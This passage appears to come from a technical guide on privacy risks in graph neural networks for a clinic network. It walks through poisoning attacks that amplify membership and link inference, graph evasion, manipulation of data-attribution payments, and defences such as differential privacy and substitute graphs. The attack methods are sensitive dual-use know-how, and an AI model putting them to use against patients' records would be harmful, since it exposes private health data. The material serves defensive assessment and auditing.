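The safest choice is to withhold the names of influential patients. An outsider can train similar models and estimate how much Ana's record would matter, but can't recover the office's list that way. Withholding feature scores is less effective, because an attacker can often approximate them from predictions. In either case, the doctor loses a way to check the model's reasoning, and might not notice that Ana's high predicted risk depends on another patient's mistaken test result. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) points out that people who want payment for their data usually depend on what the developer discloses. Without scores, they would have to trust the office to pay them correctly. The office could keep the names for the staff who correct its data and, after testing the feature scores, show doctors only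 those.

As a compromise, the office could report influence by group, telling the doctor that Ana's risk rests mainly on patients over 75 with recent surgery. This is enough for a rough check, but it hides the unusual individual who may explain the prediction best. Groups also need a minimum size, and the office should avoid publishing a group's total both before and after a single patient joins, because the difference would be that patient's influence.

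Adding noise works better for published values than for lists of names. If the office adds noise to the ranking, different patients may appear on the list, but all of them will still be patients whose records were used in training. The noise would make the doctor's explanation less accurate while giving the patients little protection.

The office could also show only patients who have consented. It should then rank only those patients, because if it ranked everyone and deleted those who had not consented, a gap at the top of Ana's list would suggest that her own record had been there. Doctors with unusual patients may find that nobody comparable has consented. Shokri and colleagues warn that minorities may have to accept either greater exposure or poorer explanations. Patients also need to know what they are agreeing to, since someone with a rare condition could appear on many lists and cannot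 easily predict this. Before release, the assessor should request an explanation for every patient who refused and confirm that none of these patients appears in any of the explanations.

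## Allowing for attackers who alter the training data

The doctor, the clerk and the contractor all attack a model that someone else has already trained. A clinic that supplies training records can attack earlier through poisoning, which means sending the office a set of records chosen to change what the model learns.

A poisoner may want to make the model leak more about other people's records or contacts (a privacy aim) or make a particular mistake, such as rating a carrier as low risk (an integrity aim). An assessor should test for these separately, by counting the secrets an attacker learns for privacy, and the predictions that change for integrity, even if the attacker learns nothing private.

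### Making one record matter more

*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) adds a step to the membership game in which the attacker contributes some records to the training data before the challenger trains the model. The attacker can do this only once, and afterwards can only query the finished model.

The attacker needs to raise the self-influence of Ana's record, so that training on it makes more difference. Sending in copies of the record would not help, because the model would then be confident about Ana whether or not the office had trained on her own record. Sending in records that conflict with hers can help, because they make her true record look like an exception that the model is unlikely to get right unless it was trained on that record. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, Tramèr and colleagues prove that an attacker can make the target's record the deciding vote, so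 that one prediction reveals membership with certainty.

The results are less clear-cut for neural networks, but poisoning can still have a large effect. For one CIFAR-10 image of a ship, the model's confidence in the correct label was at least 99.98% whether or not it had trained on the image. After poisoning, confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% if the model had trained on the image, and at most 2.4% if it had not. Any confidence above 2.4% therefore identified the image as a member of the training set.

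Across 250 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images, adding eight records per image raised LiRA's true-positive rate from 7% to 59% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On CIFAR-100, poisoning raised it from 22% to 69%. Eight records are 0.03% of the training set, but the researchers attacked all 250 images at once, adding up to 4,000 records in total, and test accuracy fell from 92% to 88%. They got similar results with 50 targets, so the attack doesn't seem to depend on the large total. An attacker interested only in Ana would probably leave accuracy almost unchanged.

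Poisoning increased the risk most for the records that had seemed safest. Among the 5% of images that were hardest to identify as members, adding four records per image raised the true-positive rate from 0.1% to 43%. The rate for the easiest 5% was already 73% and changed little. An assessor who tests only unusual patients would miss this risk.

Poisoning also reduced the computation the attack needed. Without poisoning, a single confidence threshold for all images did no better than guessing at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With 16 added records per target, this method found 43% of members without any shadow models. The attacker also did not need the exact record, as using a similar image instead reduced the true-positive rate by a factor of less than 1.6.

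These figures are for photographs, and results may differ for patient records. But Tramèr and colleagues also tested poisoning on Adult, a dataset of census records, where it raised the true-positive rate of an attack that infers gender by a factor of about thirty.

An attacker who contributes a large share of the training data can make everyone else's records easier to detect at once. When the attacker supplied half of the CIFAR-10 training data, the true-positive rate across all the other party's records rose from 9% to 16%. Secure multiparty computation, which would let two hospitals train a model together without showing each other their records, would not stop this attack, because the hostile hospital follows the protocol and only chooses what data to put in.

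### Contributing part of a graph

In *VertexSerum*, Ding, Duan and colleagues apply the same idea to links. Their attacker contributes about 10% of the training nodes and slightly alters those nodes' features, without changing labels or links, to make the trained model give more similar predictions to linked nodes and less similar ones to unlinked nodes. The attacker then runs a similarity-based link attack. Ding and colleagues concentrate on pairs in the same class, whose predictions are similar even without a link. On a graph of products bought together on Amazon, the existing attack had an AUC of 0.919 over all pairs but only 0.813 within one class.

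VertexSerum improves AUC by a reported average of 9.8%, but most of that gain comes from a better classifier for detecting links, not from poisoning. Across the twelve combinations of graph and network tested, the average AUC within a class was 0.877 for the old attack, 0.940 with the new classifier alone and 0.963 with both the classifier and poisoning. Poisoning therefore added about 0.02 with the new classifier. With the old classifier, it made almost no difference on average and lowered the AUC in four of the twelve cases.

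The paper's validation pairs come from the attacker's own part of the graph, where the attacker already knows the links. An assessor repeating the test should measure success on contacts that other clinics recorded.

Yang and colleagues' attacks target federated learning. Each hospital trains on its own patients and sends parameter updates to a server, which combines them into a shared model. In the stronger attack, GALIA, a hostile hospital records the model's predictions for some target patients late in training. It then sends updates that disrupt what the model has learned about one of its own patients, and checks which targets' predictions shift. A large shift suggests that the target is linked to that patient. In a weaker version, LFLIA, the hospital changes only its own patient's label.

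With one hostile hospital out of five, GALIA's precision on the citation graph Cora was 95%, compared with 77% for LinkTeller. The difference doesn't measure what poisoning adds, because the two attacks work differently and GALIA can't run without the disruption. A useful control would compare predictions before and after an equal period of normal training, to see how much they drift anyway. Drift matters because changing the parameters can move everyone's predictions, so the rule that influence stops after $k$ hops no longer applies.

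The 95% precision figure covers neighbours up to three hops away and counts a guess as correct only if the attack gets the distance right. Yet GALIA's AUC was only 0.72 for telling direct neighbours from two-hop neighbours, compared with 0.98 for telling direct neighbours from unlinked nodes. Such high precision therefore seems unlikely unless most of the neighbours tested were at the same distance. An assessor should report the results for direct neighbours separately.

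| Attack | Share the attacker controls | Without poisoning | With poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Truth Serum*, one target (CIFAR-10) | 0.03% of records | 7% of members found | 59% |
| *Truth Serum*, all other records (CIFAR-10) | 50% of records | 9% of members found | 16% |
| *VertexSerum*, same classifier | 10% of training nodes | AUC 0.940 | AUC 0.963 |
| GALIA (Cora) | One hospital in five | No matching test | 95% precision |

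The first two rows use a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The evidence that poisoning increases leakage is much stronger for membership than for links.

### Changing a prediction

An attacker can also use influence to find the changes that would move a prediction most. In *Efficient, Direct, and Restricted Black-Box Graph Evasion Attacks*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) use it to choose a few links to add to or remove from one node, so that a GNN puts the node in a class the attacker has chosen. This is evasion rather than poisoning, because the links change at prediction time and the trained model stays the same.

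The attacker doesn't need the model's parameters. Under simplifying assumptions, Wang and colleagues prove that one node's influence on another in a graph convolutional network is proportional to its influence in label propagation, an older method that spreads known labels along links and learns no parameters. The attacker can calculate the label-propagation influence from the links and labels around the target, using the model's predictions where labels are unknown.

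With four changed links per target, the attack succeeded on 93% of targets in Cora, compared with 80% for an attack planned on a substitute model. Nodes with few links were easier to attack. Against a two-layer network, four changes were enough for every target with four or fewer links, but for at most 83% of targets with more. In the clinic network, a few false contacts could therefore matter most for patients with very few contacts.

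This attack reveals nothing private, and the attacker must already know the links around the target. A privacy leak could reveal those links, so someone who first used LinkTeller to find Ana's contacts would be better placed to change her predicted risk. A later attack, *GAIM* (2024), also uses influence for black-box evasion but alters nodes rather than links.

An attacker can also use influence to choose changes to the training data, as Rosser and colleagues did with small edits. On CIFAR-10, editing 0.2% of the training data could be about as effective as inserting openly poisoned examples, and the effect carried over to models with different architectures. The office therefore has to know who can edit old records, as well as look for suspicious new patients.

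### Manipulating the scores themselves

If the office pays patients or clinics according to influence, they have a reason to inflate their scores. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, study a scheme that pays for the $k$ most influential training records for each test record. The attacker contributes real data with small alterations. The attacker raised the payment to between 1.85 and 6.43 times its original level, using only queries to an earlier version of the model.

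The attack works because influence methods tend to give outliers high scores. Outliers are also easier to identify as members of the training set, so a clinic that altered its patients' records to earn more might also expose those patients to membership inference. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) extends the concern about manipulation to fairness, where people may also gain by changing the results of influence scoring.

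The model's owner can manipulate influence scores without altering anyone's data. Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026), in *FU-AUTHOR*, consider a company that pays authors according to their books' influence on a language model's output. They trained a small model on 20 books, 15 of which earned payments. Further training on those 15 lowered their authors' share by 9.1% under the scoring method TRAK and by 6.9% under another method, LoGra, probably because these scores depend on gradients, which shrink as a model learns a text better. When they also made the model partly unlearn the other five books, the reductions reached 62.5% under TRAK and 16.7% under LoGra.

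Keating and colleagues argue that the company still gets the value of the authors' work. The evidence for the largest reductions is mixed. A language model acting as judge matched the output to the right book more often than before, but accuracy at predicting the next word in the authors' text fell from 68% to 48%. The smaller reductions lowered accuracy less and are perhaps more worrying, since they came from ordinary further training. An assessor who receives influence scores from the office should ask which version of the model produced them and how that version was trained.

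### What the assessor should check

The assessor should first list everyone who can add or change a training record, label, contact or model update, and note the largest share that any one of them controls. The list should include people who seem able to act only after training. For example, the fictitious patients a clerk registered in February may enter the next training run if nobody deletes them.

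The next question is how the office screens contributions. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) describes defences that reject records which lower accuracy, look for outliers, or use a small trusted dataset to guide training. An accuracy check would probably detect GALIA, which cut training accuracy on Cora from about 95% to 71% during the attack. It could easily miss VertexSerum, which lowered a convolutional network's accuracy on the same graph only from 89.1% to 88.2%. Outlier checks may catch records with implausible labels, but they will also flag genuine patients with unusual conditions, so someone has to review the flagged records before deleting any.

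A detector that filters out hospitals with abnormal updates weakened GALIA but did not stop it, reducing GALIA's precision on Cora from 95% to 70%. LFLIA, which needs less access, kept a precision of 74%.

The office can also use influence to find poisoned data. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) ranks training examples by their average influence on 1,000 clean documents and passes the top group to a second filter. This narrows the search but can miss a lot of poisoned data, just as the ranking by Panda and colleagues missed many of their planted instructions. A record meant to expose one patient might be even harder to find this way, because it may have little influence on anyone else.

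Finally, the assessor should ask whether anyone tested for leakage with a hostile contributor. If not, the results apply only to attackers who cannot affect training. The assessor can then train separate copies of the model with and without a hostile contribution and run the same attack on the same patients each time. The patients should include some who looked safe in the ordinary test. This extra test matters even if the office already has a defence. When Tramèr and colleagues tightly limited how much loss any one record could contribute to training, ordinary membership inference fell almost to chance, but poisoning still made the attack up to three times as successful at low false-positive rates.

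The assessor can also use these copies to test integrity, by counting how many of the chosen patients move to the class the attacker wanted. Some predictions will change whenever the office retrains, so the comparison should include copies trained with a harmless contribution of the same size.

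## Choosing a defence and testing it

A defence against membership inference may not protect the contact list, so the office has to choose its defences based on what it wants to keep secret. Differential privacy, the main defence with a mathematical guarantee, has separate versions for protecting records and links. Other defences add noise to the outputs, replace the graph, or restrict what users can do.

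### Differential privacy for records and for links

Differential privacy limits how much one piece of data can change the probability of any output. Let $M$ be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as a training run with added noise. It satisfies record-level differential privacy with strength $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

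$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

Edge-level differential privacy uses the same formula, but $D$ and $D'$ are two graphs that differ in one link. A smaller epsilon gives a stronger guarantee. Some methods satisfy a slightly weaker version, which adds a small constant $\delta$ to the right-hand side.

If $S$ is the set of outputs that lead an attacker to guess "member", the record-level formula limits the true-positive rate of membership inference to $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the false-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attacker can identify at most 0.27% of members when epsilon is 1, and about 5.5% when it is 4. When epsilon is 7, the limit is above 100% and has no effect. The guarantee holds whatever other records are in the data, including poisoned records from a hostile clinic.

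The usual way to get this guarantee is to cap each record's effect on every training step and then add noise. This is harder with a GNN because Ben's record also affects the losses of his contacts. In their study of attacks on graph structure, Fu and colleagues consider only edge-level guarantees because removing one node can, in the worst case, remove almost every link in the graph.

Training with record-level privacy does not hide February's contacts. The toy model that averages patients' numbers has no training data, so it satisfies the guarantee with an epsilon of 0, the strongest possible, yet it still leaks contacts to LinkTeller. Edge-level privacy protects contacts but doesn't stop a model from memorising Ana's test result.

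### Adding noise to the contact list

Wu and colleagues tested LinkTeller against two ways of making a graph private. EdgeRand, which they adapted from earlier work on clustering, goes through every pair of patients. With probability $s$ it throws away the true entry and writes "linked" or "not linked" at random. A real link therefore survives with probability $1-s/2$, and a false one appears with probability $s/2$. The ratio of the two is what an attacker can learn from one entry, so

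$$\varepsilon=\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{s}-1\right)$$

LapGraph, their own method, first uses a small part of epsilon to make a noisy estimate of the number of links. It then adds random noise to every entry in the table of links and keeps only the largest entries, matching the estimated number of links.

For 500 patients with 250 contacts, the two methods would on average produce these lists:

| Epsilon | EdgeRand: real contacts kept | EdgeRand: false contacts added | EdgeRand: share of the list that is real | LapGraph: real contacts in a list of 250 |
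|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 183 | 33,500 | 0.5% | 1 |
| 3 | 238 | 5,900 | 3.9% | 10 |
| 5 | 248 | 830 | 23% | 57 |
| 7 | 250 | 110 | 69% | 166 |

(The LapGraph column assumes that the estimated count is right and that almost all of epsilon is left for the noise.)

EdgeRand adds so many false contacts that the real ones are hard to pick out. LapGraph keeps the list short but loses most of the real contacts unless epsilon is large. EdgeRand's longer lists also take up more memory, and on Flickr it ran out on an 11-gigabyte graphics card at every epsilon from 1 to 4, while LapGraph did not.

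The office has to use the noisy list for predictions as well as for training. Wu and colleagues add the noise once and use the same noisy graph throughout, so further queries reveal nothing more. If the office drew fresh noise for each query, an attacker could average out the noise by repeating queries. The same problem arises more slowly if the office publishes the list with fresh noise every day, because the epsilons add up for any contact that stays on the list.

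### How far the guarantee limits precision

Edge-level privacy also limits the precision of any link attack. Let $k$ be the graph density, $p_1$ the probability that the attack names a linked pair, and $p_0$ the probability that it names an unlinked one. The guarantee means that $p_1\le e^{\varepsilon}p_0$. Putting this into the formula for precision gives

$$\text{precision}=\frac{k\,p_1}{k\,p_1+(1-k)\,p_0}\;\le\;\frac{k\,e^{\varepsilon}}{k\,e^{\varepsilon}+1-k}\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}k$$

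Wu and colleagues state the bound in its last and simplest form. At a density of 1%, an epsilon of $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) caps precision at 2%, twice what guessing would achieve. Above an epsilon of about 4.6, the simple bound exceeds 100% and no longer limits precision. The middle expression still limits it, to 50% at 4.6 and 92% at 7. EdgeRand reaches this tighter cap exactly. The fourth column of the table above gives the precision of an attacker who named every contact on the noisy list.

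The density in the formula is the density of the group the attacker asks about. Patients on one ward meet far more often than patients across the hospital, so the cap is looser for them. The derivation also assumes that the attacker knows nothing else that would make one pair more likely than another. A doctor who estimates from ward records that two patients have a 20% chance of having met could raise that estimate to 33% at an epsilon of $\ln 2$. Real contacts also come in clusters. If Ana and Ben met, they probably share other contacts, so those links are also evidence that they met. The bound leaves this out because it assumes a random graph, in which one link is no evidence of another.

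Differential privacy poses a more basic difficulty for the clinic network, because if one contact can barely change any output, it can barely change Ana's predicted risk. Suppose the system would flag Ana as high-risk 5% of the time if she had never met Ben. At an epsilon of $\ln 2$, it can flag her at most 10% of the time if she has met him, even if he is a known carrier. An infection model should react to that kind of contact. Differential privacy suits models that learn from broad patterns in a graph much better than models in which a single link matters.

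### What noise did to LinkTeller

Wu and colleagues point out that the bound may be stricter than necessary, since a weaker guarantee might stop real attacks just as well. They therefore ran LinkTeller against both methods at every whole-number value of epsilon from 1 to 10. The attack's F1 score was almost zero at small values and came close to its score against an unprotected model at large ones.

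Patients with many contacts got less protection than those with few. The defence adds noise to every pair independently, so it distorts a short list of contacts more than a long one. Wu and colleagues did not find that accuracy fell faster for nodes with few links as the noise grew. An office that reports only the average could still miss how exposed its best-connected patients are.

Whether the noise is worth adding depends on how much the graph improves the model's predictions. Wu and colleagues compared each private model with an ordinary neural network that uses no links and so can't leak any. On the Russian Twitch graph at an epsilon of 7, the private model predicted better than this network, and the attack's success was fairly low, especially for users with few links. In most of their tests, though, the graph added only a little accuracy, and enough noise to stop the attack removed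 more than that. On PPI, the graph did not improve predictions at all, so the sensible defence was to drop it.

### Six private methods against a stronger attack

Fu and colleagues tested EdgeRand, LapGraph (which they call LapEdge) and four newer edge-private methods. Their attacker tries to reconstruct all the links in part of the training graph, and knows every node's features and exactly how many links there are. They score the result by its Jaccard similarity to the true graph, which is the number of links in both graphs divided by the number in either. With $E_T$ for the true links and $E_A$ for the attacker's guesses,

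$$\text{leakage}=\frac{|E_T\cap E_A|}{|E_T\cup E_A|}$$

This measure is stricter than precision. An attacker who names as many links as there really are, and gets half of them right, scores 33% on it, compared with 50% for precision.

For each dataset they took five target graphs of 100 nodes each, by starting at a random node and following links outwards. The model was a two-layer graph convolutional network. The influence-based attack was an adaptation of infiltration, and the similarity-based ones came from *Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks*. On the citation graph Cora, with an epsilon of 7 for all six methods, the results were:

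| Protection | Leakage to the influence-based attack | Leakage to the better similarity-based attack | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 28% | 83% |
| EdgeRand | 96% | 26% | 74% |
| LapGraph | 72% | 26% | 62% |
| Eclipse | 30% | 19% | 72% |
| LPGNet | 17% | 25% | 70% |
| PrivGraph | 13% | 3% | 44% |
| GAP | 1.5% | 5% | 59% |

Without protection, the second similarity-based attack scored 26%. The influence-based attack's perfect score is partly due to the shallow network, where an added node has little effect beyond its direct neighbours. When Fu and colleagues attacked whole graphs, the influence-based attack again recovered every link, while the similarity-based attacks scored between 6% and 11%.

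The attack's 96% score against EdgeRand is roughly what you would expect from the arithmetic, though it may look like a failure of differential privacy. At an epsilon of 7, EdgeRand turns about one in 1,100 unlinked pairs into a false link. A target of 100 nodes has 4,950 pairs, so EdgeRand adds about four false links to roughly 160 real ones. An attack that recovered this noisy graph perfectly would score about 97%.

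The choice of targets matters here, because following links outwards finds dense parts of the graph. Random guessing scored 1.66% on the Cora targets, which implies a density of about 3.3%, more than twenty times that of the whole graph. Across all of Cora, the same noise would add about 3,300 false links to 5,429 real ones. That is enough to hurt the model's accuracy, and an attacker who recovered the noisy graph perfectly would score only about 62%. The office would have the same problem with a ward, because noise spread evenly over the hospital would reduce accuracy everywhere and give the least protection where patients meet most.

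GAP adds noise each time the network pools information from neighbours. On Cora, it stopped the influence-based attack but lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points, to 59%. Fu and colleagues describe that as close to random guessing between two classes, but Cora has seven classes, so picking one at random would be right about 14% of the time. A model that ignores the links would be a better comparison, but they don't include one. On LastFM, GAP held the influence-based attack to 4%, no better than guessing, but a similarity-based attack still scored 17%. An assessor who tested only one kind of attack could easily have approved the wrong method.

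Lowering epsilon did not make the older methods viable. At an epsilon of 3, EdgeRand's leakage on Cora fell to 23%, but the model's accuracy fell to 30%.

### Training on a substitute graph

Fu and colleagues propose a different defence, Private Graph Reconstruction (PGR). It trains the final model on an artificial graph that contains none of the real links.

1. Train an ordinary model on the real graph and record the labels it predicts.
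2. Start an artificial graph with the same nodes and no links.
3. Train a new model for one step on the artificial graph.
4. Estimate how much each possible new link would help the new model match the recorded labels, and ignore every pair that is linked in the real graph.
5. Add the most helpful link, then repeat from step 3 until the graph has the chosen number of links.

On Cora, this cut leakage to the influence-based attack from 100% to 0.8% and leakage to the similarity-based attacks to about 3%, with no loss of accuracy. The largest accuracy loss on any dataset was 0.87%, although the paper's introduction gives the maximum as 0.1%. On Emory, a dense social network, an artificial graph with only 3% as many links as the original was enough.

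A leakage of 0.8% is lower than random guessing would give, because the attacker recovers artificial links, which the method guarantees are not real. Fu and colleagues tested an attacker who knows this, removes the recovered links from the candidates, and attacks again. The leakage rose by at most 0.4%. Ruling out a few pairs helps little in a sparse graph because nearly all pairs are unlinked.

PGR has no formal privacy guarantee of its own. The labels in step 1 come from a model trained on the real links, so they can reveal some information about those links. In a balanced test on Cora, the infiltration attack's accuracy fell from 100% to 50%, which is no better than guessing, but a similarity-based attack was still right 66% of the time. Combining PGR with an edge-private method can provide a guarantee, though some combinations must drop the rule that the two graphs share no links. Dense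 graphs are also harder to protect. On Emory, leakage stayed between 9% and 13%, compared with 10% for guessing.

For the clinic, PGR's main limit is that it protects only the graph used in training. It could protect January's contacts if the office predicts only for January's patients and uses only the artificial graph. If the office then gives the model February's real contacts, LinkTeller can recover those as before.

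### Adding noise to the predictions

GRID changes the probabilities that users see and leaves the model and the graph alone. Lou and colleagues designed it against similarity-based attacks. It adds just enough noise to make the predictions for linked nodes about as similar as those for nodes several hops apart (three in most of their tests). The noise must not change which class is most likely, and its total size must stay within a set budget. To save time, GRID alters the predictions for only a subset of nodes, chosen to cover the links that need hiding. On the citation graph Pubmed, this subset was 3,201 of 19,717 nodes.

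GRID guarantees that the predicted class never changes, but it does not guarantee privacy. The guarantee is less useful to a doctor who reads the probabilities, because those can still change. With two classes, the recommended budget of 0.4 allows each probability to move by 0.2, so Ana's carrier risk of 0.15 could appear as 0.35.

To defend against influence-based attacks, Lou and colleagues recalculated the noise at each query. They tested this defence on attention networks, using five datasets. For both LinkTeller and infiltration attacks, precision and AUC fell from between 72% and 92% to roughly 60%. Recall fell by only 6 to 10 percentage points. On Cora, for example, LinkTeller still found 75% of the links, down from 85%.

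Those figures need checking before anyone relies on them. On each of the five datasets, LinkTeller's AUC under GRID matches, to two decimal places, the AUC the paper gives for a different, similarity-based attack. Infiltration's scores also exceed LinkTeller's by a multiple of half a percentage point in 37 of 40 comparisons. If the two attacks had been measured separately, this would happen in about one comparison in fifty. Both patterns suggest a mistake in how the results were compiled.

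This kind of noise may also fail to hide influence. GRID calculates the noise for Ana's prediction partly from the predictions for her contacts. If Ben's prediction changes, her noise can change with it, so the noise may reveal some of the influence it is meant to hide. An assessor could test this by repeating the same edit many times and averaging the results.

### Does a fixed training graph rule out influence attacks?

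Influence-based attacks can work on transductive models. Lou and colleagues argue that these attacks do not suit such models because they query the model with newly added nodes, and give them less attention partly for that reason. However, Fu and colleagues attacked transductive models with infiltration and recovered every link. LinkTeller adds no nodes, and Wu and colleagues used it successfully on three transductive citation graphs.

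An influence-based attack depends on users being able to change the input after training. Someone can train a graph convolutional network on a fixed graph and still run it on altered features or on a graph with an extra node. But if the office computes every prediction once and publishes the results as a fixed table, nobody can edit Ben's record and see whether Ana's predicted risk changes. Lou and colleagues would be right about that service. A similarity-based attack would still be possible, since it needs only the table.

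The office could get much of this protection without giving up new predictions. It could take each patient's features directly from the medical record, update predictions once a night, and refuse features typed in by a doctor. The doctor in the first threat model would then have no harmless-looking way to scale Ben's features by 1%.

### Guarantees against added patients

Controls on editing don't stop a clerk who registers fictitious patients. To defend against this attacker, Zari and colleagues proposed one-node-one-edge privacy along with their node injection attack. This definition treats two graphs as neighbours if one has an extra node with a single link, and the guarantee limits how much that addition can change the probability of any output. If nobody can tell from the predictions whether Dora has joined the graph, her arrival can't reveal whom Ana has met.

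The guarantee weakens as the attacker adds more fictitious patients. GNNBleed uses three, with one contact each, so an epsilon of 1 becomes 3, and an output can become up to 20 times as likely instead of 2.7 times. The definition also applies equally to Dora and to real patients. A newly admitted carrier who has met only Ana is an extra node with a single link, so the model would have to ignore most of that carrier's effect too. If the office instead checked that every registered patient exists, the model would lose much less accuracy.

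### Limits on queries and alarms

An alarm that detects LinkTeller's repeated, nearly identical submissions will also go off when a doctor corrects a typing error and resubmits the list. An attacker can make this pattern harder to detect by changing the mix of patients each time, splitting the submissions among several accounts, or making edits that look like real updates. The office should therefore test an alarm on its own logs and on a simulated attack, and report how many honest doctors the alarm would stop.

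Wu and colleagues suggest choosing a query limit that hurts the attack more than it hurts ordinary users. Such a limit works better against someone who wants to know everyone's contacts than against someone interested in one person. Ten submissions a month for each patient would be too few for the full LinkTeller attack. But suppose a doctor with 200 patients wants to know only which one of the other 199 Ana has met. The doctor can edit the records of half of them at once and see whether Ana's predicted risk changes, then edit half of the remaining suspects, and so on. Eight edited submissions and one unedited one would be enough if nobody else on the list can affect Ana's prediction. Contacts of contacts would make the search longer and less certain. An assessor should also test this targeted search before recommending a limit.

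### Deleted contacts

*Unlearning Inversion Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* shows that when the office adjusts a trained model to remove the influence of a deleted contact, the adjustment can point to what was removed. The model's confidence tends to drop for the nodes at the ends of a deleted link, and an attacker can use that drop to narrow the search. An attacker who saved predictions from before the deletion can more simply look for the patients whose predicted risks changed most.

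The office can make this harder by collecting deletion requests and retraining the model on a regular schedule, when many other things also change. To test an unlearning method, the assessor can use the earlier comparison with a retrained model, testing the same pairs on both models. If the attack does better on the adjusted model than on the retrained one, the method has left a trace or created a new one. The assessor should also compare old and new predictions, because a method can pass the first test and fail this one.

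### Auditing a claimed guarantee

A supplier may sell the office a "differentially private" model or graph generator with a stated epsilon, but a software error can break the guarantee even if the proof is correct. LapGraph, for instance, loses its guarantee if the programmer uses the true number of links instead of the noisy estimate. EdgeRand loses its guarantee if the model trains on the noisy list of links but uses the real one for predictions.

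The definition itself suggests a test. The assessor prepares two contact lists that are identical except for one link, runs the supplier's whole procedure many times on each, and looks for any output that appears more often when the link is present. If a test flags the link in a share TPR of the runs that have it and a share FPR of the runs that don't, then

$$\varepsilon\ge\ln\frac{\text{TPR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}}$$

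Suppose the supplier claims an epsilon of 1 with $\delta = 0$. The test flags the link in 300 of 1,000 runs with the link and in 50 of 1,000 runs without it. The ratio is 6, so epsilon is at least ln 6, or about 1.8. A generous allowance for chance lowers this bound to about 1.4, which is still above 1, so the claim is false.

Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one, because a better test might find a difference. It helps to test links where an error would be easiest to detect, such as the link between an isolated patient and their only contact. The assessor should choose the test on one batch of runs and count its successes on another.

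High attack scores on a real graph can't replace this audit. On Cora, Fu and colleagues report a leakage of 23% for the method Eclipse at an epsilon of 1, which means that about 37% of the attacker's guesses were right. The simple precision bound at the density of those targets would be about 9%. Eclipse may still satisfy its guarantee, because an attacker can guess many links in a citation graph from the papers' topics alone, and the bound doesn't account for that knowledge. A software bug could also produce the same result. Testing Eclipse on the graph with and without a single link would distinguish the two explanations, since the papers' topics are the same in both versions.

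### A procedure for the clinic

1. Write down the secret, where it resides and which attacker the office is worried about. If the contractor's file includes January's contact list, remove the list from the file before doing anything else.
2. Train a model without the contact list. If it predicts nearly as well, use it and stop worrying about links. Test it for membership as usual.
3. Take away abilities that users don't need. Draw features from the medical record, verify new patients, update predictions on a schedule, and withhold explanations that name patients or contacts.
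4. If membership is the secret, train with record-level privacy. Choose epsilon from the share of members the office could tolerate an attacker finding at a low false-positive rate, and make sure that the guarantee covers a patient's effect on their contacts.
5. If links are the secret, apply edge-level privacy to every list the model uses, including the one for predictions. Calculate the precision cap for the densest ward and for an attacker who knows the ward records. An office that needs to protect both secrets needs both guarantees.
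6. Compare the protected model with the one from step 2. If the noise has made it less accurate than a model with no contacts, choose the model with no contacts.
7. Audit the claimed epsilon, then rerun the attacks against the finished service. Include an influence-based attack, a similarity-based attack and an attacker who knows how the defence works. Use the same patients and the same scoring as before the defence, and give separate results for patients with many contacts.
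8. Repeat the tests when the model, the contact list or users' permissions change.

The clinic may well reach step 6 and find that no setting is both private and useful, because the doctors want the predictions to reflect even a single contact with a carrier. The office would then have to restrict the graph-based predictions to staff who are already allowed to see the contacts, and give everyone else a model that doesn't use the contacts.
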